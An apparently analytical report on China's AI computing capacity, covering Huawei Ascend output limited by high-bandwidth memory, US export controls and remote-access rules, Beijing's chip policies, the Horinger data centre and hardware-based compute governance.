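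The estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents seems to adjust for idle chips twice. Corvino's annual training total, 298 million H100-hours, would keep 34,000 chips busy on average, so about 271,000 would be working at any moment across training and inference. If those are 20% of the stock, China has 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The close match between the two ChinaTalk totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

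### Why the totals differ

Adding the chips that Epoch's ownership count leaves out gives a total slightly above the official one.

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally (Epoch AI) | just over 1.0 |
| Chips from nine other Chinese makers (ChinaTalk) | 0.2 |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 0.66 |
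| Total | about 1.9 |
| Official total | 1.6 |

With ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggling, the total would be about 1.7 million, almost the same as the official total. Smuggled chips can plausibly appear in official data, since selling them is legal inside China and their owners may report them like any others. Officials might miss some private clusters, and chips sold but still in warehouses appear only in the sales count. Epoch assumes about four months pass between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use.

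Numerical precision explains little of the difference between Epoch's figures and the official Chinese ones. Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed and Chinese officials use 16-bit speed, but most of these chips, including the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits, so their relative speeds hardly change. A bigger risk is that data centres report the wrong rating. Nvidia also advertises speeds for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, and these are twice as high as its standard ratings. If many centres followed Xiamen's rule of reporting a maker's highest figure, the official total would be too high.

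Older chips probably add little. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 has a 16-bit rating of 125 TFLOPS, so even half a million of them would be equivalent to only 63,000 H100s. Idle chips can't explain the gap either, because both methods count them. Officials also don't seem to have included much planned capacity, since their total isn't well above the chip count.

China's share of the world's computing depends on what is counted. It is just over 5% for legally acquired chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, 8% by the official total, and 14% if ChinaTalk is right about smuggled chips and machines rented abroad. A later study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traced chips through customs records and found that about 10% of AI computing since 2022 had gone to China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% to the United States.

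China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably falling, even though its official total is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of new chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it doubled to about 40 million H100-equivalents in the nine months to September 2026. China's official total grew by 63% over the same period, so its share would have fallen from 8% to about 6.5%.

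### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry prints processor dies on silicon wafers, and a memory maker stacks thinner dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. The scarcest part determines how many chips the industry can finish.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the country's advanced processors. US export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and riskier. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own plants.

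The yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects are scattered at random, it is roughly:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%.

This helps to explain the design of Huawei's latest chips. The Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 contains two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, enough for about 7 working 910Cs or 25 working 950s before packaging. Each 950 is slower at 16 bits, but a wafer of them would deliver more than twice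 as much computing as a wafer of 910Cs.

SMIC does not publish its yields, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Judging by them, wafers were probably not the main constraint. Huawei could get enough dies for 1.7 million 910Cs or 6 million 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025.

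Before that, Huawei relied on more than 2.9 million dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which it obtained despite US export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for at most 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about mid-2026.

China has a much tighter supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its companies bought 13 million foreign stacks before US restrictions took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the restrictions and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the whole stock would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

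CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. CXMT already makes large amounts of ordinary memory, but HBM requires extra equipment to drill vertical connections through each die and stack the dies accurately.

Most of the growth in CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during 2026 comes too late to increase that year's output of AI chips. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis figures in which production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory that CXMT started making between about August 2025 and July 2026.

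Packaging matters partly because failures waste scarce memory. Huawei can lose eight stacks of HBM and two good processor dies each time a 910C package fails, and Epoch assumes that 80% of packages work. China has large and experienced packaging companies, but Huawei's planned chips need bigger packages with more parts, which are harder to assemble.

### How many chips will Huawei make in 2026?

Estimates of chip output differ even for past years. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000. You et al. use a figure of about 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives the most detail. They suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

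Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910C chips in 2026, from about 300,000. Epoch cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds that year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed 2 million in *China's AI Chip Deficit* to test whether even a generous figure would change its conclusions.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | Basis |
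|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese-made HBM only |
| Bloomberg | about 600,000 (910C only) | Reported production plan |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Sum of all memory sources |
| Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million | Huawei's reported expectations |
| CFR | 2 million | Generous assumption |

Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. For the stock of foreign HBM, it assumed that Huawei had received 80% of the 13 million stacks, each with 16 gigabytes, and subtracted the memory in chips that Huawei had already made:

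13 million × 80% × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB received

(300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 80% ≈ 122 million GB used

The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after packaging losses. Epoch added another 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips had probably used smuggled memory, which left more of the stock for 2026. The last column of the next table converts each group of chips by its rated speed.

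| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stock and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Epoch estimates Huawei's total production at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% within Epoch's margins of error.

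Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese HBM are closer to each other than their totals are. Two million 16-gigabyte stacks hold 32 million gigabytes. Epoch puts Huawei's share at 75%, which would be 24 million gigabytes, and the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM hold 23 million. The totals differ mainly because Epoch includes foreign memory and the 950PR, which has no HBM.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei built half of its 2026 chips around it. Slower memory works for the 950PR because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches when reading prompts. The other half, which is better suited to training, provides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and most of those depend on foreign HBM. The original warning was therefore more accurate for training than the difference between 300,000 and 1.5 million chips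 suggests.

If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch assumes elsewhere, the whole industry would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 800,000 in the first nine months at an even pace. The official total rose by about 1 million in those nine months. Imports and smuggled chips could account for the difference, so the reported growth in 2026 looks more believable than the jump at the end of 2025.

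In September 2026, Huawei shelved a global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). At least one cluster for foreign customers still opened in November.

### From a memory limit to a performance limit

Once the stock of foreign HBM runs out, Huawei's output will depend much more on Chinese HBM. Epoch estimates that using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. It attributes the gap to differences in how much usable memory each company gets and how much computing power each pairs with a gigabyte of memory.

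| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Chinese memory production would grow fast enough to close much of the first gap, but Nvidia's faster chips would widen the second. The 2028 estimate depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not yet released. Early reports put its memory at 1 terabyte, but Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes because memory is scarce worldwide. If Nvidia used more memory in each chip, it could make fewer chips from the same supply, and Huawei's share would be larger.

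Epoch's 1% estimate also leaves out chips without HBM. Making another 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028 would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents and bring Huawei's share to 1.4%. Smuggling would have to grow enormously to shift the balance with Nvidia by a comparable amount. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would cost over $40 billion and still bring Huawei to only 11% of Nvidia's output.

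Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's also depends on the measure. Measured by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is often the better guide to a chip's performance when generating answers, while arithmetic speed matters more for pre-training, so the shortage should hurt training more than answer generation.

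Huawei has few ways to make each chip much faster. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030. Huawei can put more silicon into each package, but larger packages fail more often, and Nvidia is enlarging its own.

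Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. The company is starting with phone chips because they are small and produce little heat. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of stacks with two phone-sized dies would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks with two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first Ascend chip with LogicFolding for 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips should use stacked processors two years earlier, on a denser process.

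### What satellite images show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia offers a rare view of how much computing one large Chinese site contains. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the type, size and number of rooftop cooling units show roughly how much power a building can support.

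The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. The researchers excluded one zone because its buildings have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold many powerful AI chips. Elsewhere on the campus, they found four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computers. Three of the four appeared to be running in August 2026. Satellite images showed signs such as water vapour above a tower and coloured smears around fan blades, which the cameras produce when the blades are turning.

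Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also accounts for empty racks, since a reported 76% of the district's server racks are occupied, and estimates that 170 megawatts of power are in use. Images can't show which chips are inside, so the paper infers the mix from Huawei's estimated sales in the months before each building opened. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, is wide because power, occupancy and chip types are all uncertain.

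This would make Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. But it would hold only 3% of the official national total in September 2026, and about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March. The comparison with sales is not fully independent, because the researchers used the same sales estimates to decide which chips the buildings held.

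SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing. This is about 14 times as much as Horinger has, and more than two fifths of China's official total. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when another building should open with Ascend 950 chips.

Surveys of individual sites can easily miss Chinese computing capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing. However, an undiscovered site as large as Colossus 2 seems unlikely because its cooling and power equipment would be highly visible.

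### The more optimistic forecasts

China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If that figure is right, China needs to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year from September 2026, 27% more than its annualized pace in the first nine months of 2026. This looks achievable if the memory makers meet their plans or imports grow. But 9,800 EFLOPS is about 10 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028 alone.

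Some chips may stay scarce even if China meets its total. Hart also cites a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre, half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek would have to leave very few for other customers or wait for production in 2027.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented an accelerated plan for its next chips days before Epoch updated its report. Launching the chips earlier would give Huawei more computing per gigabyte of memory sooner, but it wouldn't increase the supply of memory. CFR found that even if Huawei increased production to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its computing output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

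The strongest argument for a large increase rests on memory production after 2028. Epoch calculated that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year if China processed 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM. The wafer figure is well above an existing forecast of 1.4 million. Huawei's output would be at least 13 times its 2026 level. One year's production would provide more computing than the ministry's whole target for 2030, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

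Imports could raise supply much sooner. CFR estimated that if the United States exported 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more computing than it could make at home until at least 2028. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would more than double China's official total for September.

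## How do American and Chinese rules shape who can train on what?

By December 2026, a Chinese developer could no longer count on buying or renting new Nvidia chips for a large training run. The United States had closed most legal routes, and when it reopened one in January, China let in few chips. Developers could still use domestic chips, foreign chips already in China, or modest capacity abroad.

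### What Washington restricted

US rules rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's 16-bit speed gives:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same at either precision.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they reached 4,800 on this scale and had links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. It normally refused the licences. Nvidia could still sell the H800 because its links were slower. A year later, a rule from the department's export-control agency, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), dropped the link-speed condition, so the H800 needed a licence too.

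Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP just below 2,400, where the new rule's restrictions began for most chips.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB/s, both directions) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia could freely sell to China for only about a year. The H20, its legal replacement, was too slow to be a good choice for pre-training.

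The 2023 rule, which took effect that November, also requires exporters to get a licence to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May, after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied.

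Other controls limit the chips that China can make. The first restrictions on chipmaking equipment date from 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened them and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Developers lost nothing immediately, but the 2024 rule cut off the legal supply of foreign memory for the Huawei chips they would want to buy two years later.

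The Trump administration then halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Developers who had planned their services around the chip could not be sure their next order would arrive.

### The H200 opening

In January 2026, the US government made it easier for Chinese developers to buy a much better chip, Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing speed and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200 to China. The change also covered other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed these limits.

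The conditions capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers and barred sales that would delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. The seller had to list any remote users from China and several other countries, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised users off the machines. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

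For months, hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) explains that Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. No buyer could comply with both rules. In July, the head of the US export-control agency, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

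China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. The January rule still presumed that licenses for Chinese companies' overseas units would be refused, so much of the allowance was hard to use anywhere.

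Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 3% of China's official computing total.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train models on rented chips that it was not allowed to buy. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing. The US export-control agency had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as exporting the machines (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

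It is unclear how many leading Chinese models came from such sites. Technopolis News reports that all of them show signs of training on Blackwell chips, but it doesn't describe the evidence. An export lawyer it quotes suggests the training may have happened outside China, where renting the chips could have been legal.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this route. Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the details. In H100s, the threshold is:

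12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in just under five months, but repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take more than 14 months. Renting newer chips wouldn't help much, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

Splitting the job between sites may not help either, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run that exchanged gradients between several small sites would probably fit this description. It is less clear whether the description would cover independent companies that each hosted one copy of a model and exchanged updates every few hundred steps.

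Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that operate without one could "face future export restrictions", so the main risk is to their supply of new chips. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It leaves foreign factories fewer ways to show that a processor from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This should make it harder for another company to obtain dies the way Huawei obtained millions from Taiwan.

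One exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products. ByteDance could therefore keep a large foreign cluster for TikTok's recommendations, but it could not also train a language model on those chips.

Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company told foreign cloud partners to meet a 51% non-Chinese quota. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the quota as a share of revenue. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the government's rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027. If that estimate is roughly right, Chinese customers were using, or planning to use, far more computing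 abroad than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips could provide at home.

The rule could still change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a separate bill to put remote access under export controls. If it became law, a later administration would find the policy harder to reverse.

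### What Beijing allows

China's limits on buying Nvidia chips come mostly from unpublished instructions to companies. In 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. The Financial Times later reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

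The rule for state-funded data centres is stricter. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new centres receiving any state money had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide more advanced projects case by case. The rule can also affect private developers, because a start-up that rents from a new state-backed centre will find only domestic chips there, even if no rule forbids the start-up to use Nvidia's.

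Subsidies reinforce these instructions. Electricity discounts directly reward centres for using domestic chips. MIIT also offers broader research subsidies for work on its list of technical tasks, but the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, translated by Georgetown's research centre CSET, contains no general condition that the technology run on Chinese chips.

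In October 2026 China also proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exports of 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. One proposed ban covers the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

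AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft's AI entries include computing clusters as well as models and agents. The draft also covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. A foreign customer could keep sending questions to a model in China, but a company might need permission to install the same model in Singapore.

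The draft could also complicate training abroad. A developer that rents a foreign cluster has to send its code there, and often a partly trained model. If these contain listed technology, the transfer may count as an export, depending on the final wording. Since 16 October, companies have had to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Beijing tried to keep Nvidia hardware out of the country, which encouraged companies to use it abroad, and now it wants more control over the technology they take there.

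### One developer's choice

Suppose that in December 2026 a Chinese company wants to pre-train a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes about 10²⁵ operations, in 90 days. It would need about 3,700 H100s or H200s at 35% utilisation, or about 5,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs at 30%.

Renting Nvidia chips already in China is the simplest option technically. The run would take 8 million chip-hours, which would cost about 130 million yuan at November's rental prices around Beijing. It would be hard to find 3,700 matching chips on one fast network, since new H200s have stopped arriving. The legal risk depends on where the chips came from and on the company's foreign business. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling smuggled chips within the country, but US authorities are investigating suspected diversion of chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)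 describes their criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers.

The Ascend run would take 12.3 million card-hours, so it would be cheaper only if a card cost less than about 11 yuan an hour. That excludes the cost of rewriting software, which could also take months for a team new to Ascend. The company would face little legal risk in China and might benefit from subsidies. If no cluster were free, it would have to wait for new chips. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three for similar chips from Taiwan's TSMC. At that pace, a wafer started in December would yield working chips in August 2027.

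Abroad, 3,700 H100s would be nearly five times the new threshold. A foreign operator might accept the job before the February deadline, but the run would not finish by then, and the operator would risk its future supply of Nvidia chips for a single customer. The company could instead stay below the threshold by using about 750 chips for experiments or post-training.

A company in a hurry would probably choose Nvidia chips in China if it could find them, and use the foreign site for smaller jobs. A company planning its next three models has a stronger reason to move to Ascend chips, because it can spread the cost of the new software over all three and neither government is likely to cut off its supply of the chips.

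### Do the controls slow China down or help it replace Nvidia?

Supporters of the controls argue that less computing means fewer and smaller training runs. The limit on DeepSeek's cluster in 2024, Tencent's failure to get enough GPUs in 2025 and the jump in H100 rents in 2026 all point to a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing at the end of 2025. By November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing. The controls failed to stop large-scale smuggling, but companies probably would not have paid such prices if domestic chips had been an equal substitute.

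Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said US policy had "already largely backfired". The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. By spring 2026, Huang put its share at zero. Huawei expected its revenue from AI processors to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

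Demand has shifted to domestic chips, but factories have struggled to meet it. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, hoped to triple its output to about 500,000 accelerators in 2026. In *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), TrendForce doubted that it could, because Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head and at least five other designers relied on the same SMIC production process. Only about 20% of the chips made with SMIC's newer processes worked, by TrendForce's estimate, and restrictions on equipment and spare parts left SMIC little room to expand.

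Both sides are therefore partly right, but about different controls. Limits on chip sales sent customers to Huawei and Cambricon, while limits on equipment and memory restrict how many chips those companies can make. The US government could allow more chip sales without giving China's factories better tools, or do the reverse, and the two policies would affect the switch to domestic chips quite differently.

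The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether chip sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. When Washington relaxed its rule, Beijing held back most of the chips and continued to favour domestic suppliers. By 2026, Beijing would pursue domestic substitutes even when it could import better chips. The episode is weaker evidence of what Beijing would have done in 2022, because years of controls may have since convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American supply.

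Replacing Nvidia's chips is also only part of becoming independent. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Export controls have probably reduced the computing available to Chinese developers so far, while making the domestic chip industry larger than it would have been. Memory and chip speed limit Huawei's output, so the industry's extra growth is unlikely to make up for the lost computing before the end of the decade.

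### Observing training through its hardware

Export controls are one form of compute governance, in which governments try to observe or limit AI training through the hardware it uses. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips and many megawatts of electricity for weeks, so a government that knows where the chips are has a chance of noticing the run.

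US rules already require information about who uses chips, as well as restricting sales. The H200 licences required lists of remote users, and under the November rule foreign data centres must identify their Chinese customers. A Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips to detect diversion, according to ABC News. The exemption for recommender systems also requires someone to check what a cluster is computing, as well as who rents it.

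Checking the computation itself is technically harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its data and settings. Inspectors would sample chips, rerun short parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This would reveal an undeclared run only if the sample could include any large group of chips, so inspectors would first need a nearly complete list of chips.

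When China makes its own chips, foreign governments lose much of their ability to control and track them. Washington can't refuse a licence for an Ascend chip sold in China, attach a list of users to the sale or require Huawei to build in a tracking device. It also loses the sales and customs records that help it count chips, and estimates of Huawei's output already differ widely. Satellite images help to find large sites such as Horinger, but they give only a rough idea of the computing power inside and can't distinguish training from inference.

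Beijing's monitoring platform covers nearly three quarters of China's AI capacity, and local systems such as Xiamen's record each customer's chips and hourly load. Thousands of chips running steadily for one customer over several weeks would stand out. Officials could use these records to enforce a domestic limit on training or to learn which companies were preparing large models. But the format used in Xiamen doesn't include what the chips are computing, so officials would have to ask the customer.

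The capacity outside the platform is also large enough to matter. Suppose an agreement required countries to declare every run above 10²⁶ operations. To finish such a run in 90 days at 30% utilisation, a developer would need chips with a combined speed of:

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 30%) ≈ 43 EFLOPS

That is about 57,000 Ascend 910Cs. In March 2026, 512 EFLOPS of China's AI capacity was outside the monitoring system, enough for about twelve such runs at once. Much of this capacity is probably in clusters too small to handle a run alone, but Li and colleagues' experiment with nine clusters suggests that a developer might combine them. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the computing used by each customer and each job across clusters, as the American rule tries to do with linked data centres.

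Disputes between the United States and China over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

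If the two governments agreed to limit training, the platform could help the Chinese government declare its large clusters and keep its own companies within the limit. The United States would have little reason to trust those declarations without checking them, since the Chinese government would control the data. Inspectors would need access to data centres and probably to SMIC's and Huawei's factories, because a chip missing from the production records might never appear on the platform. China would presumably want the same access to American sites. Inspectors would also need technical details of how the clusters work, and China's October draft could make it illegal to share some of those details without permission.

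## Where are the clusters built, and why there?

China's eight national computing hubs held more than 80% of its AI computing capacity in March 2026, according to CGTN. Three of those hubs surround the big eastern cities, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the capacity is in the west. Among western regions, Inner Mongolia has become a very large base because electricity there costs a third to a half of big-city prices and data takes only a few milliseconds to reach Beijing by fibre. Several leading developers train models there, but their researchers have mostly stayed in the east.

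### How the capacity divides

高 and 向 (2026) report in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that the hubs and the three newer computing-electricity zones together held more than 85% of national computing capacity by the end of July 2026. In August 2025 the hubs alone had 620 EFLOPS, according to China Daily, or about 79% of the national total that summer. The concentration in the hubs has therefore changed little. Monitoring has not kept up with construction. The national platform covered 59% of capacity in July 2026, down from 72% in March.

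Officials don't break down the national total by hub in these announcements, but figures from three provinces for the end of 2025 show part of the distribution.

| Province | All computing (EFLOPS) | AI computing (EFLOPS) | Share of China's AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia (north) | 237 | about 223 | 14% |
| Guizhou (south-west) | over 150 | over 135 | at least 8% |
| Jiangsu (east) | 88 | 66 | 4% |

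Inner Mongolia and Guizhou together had less than a quarter of the country's AI capacity, so the other six hubs must have had more than half. The totals come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *世界算力竞逐，内蒙古何以崛起？* (2026), China Daily (2026) and the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The AI figure for Inner Mongolia assumes the same proportion of AI machines as in mid-2026.

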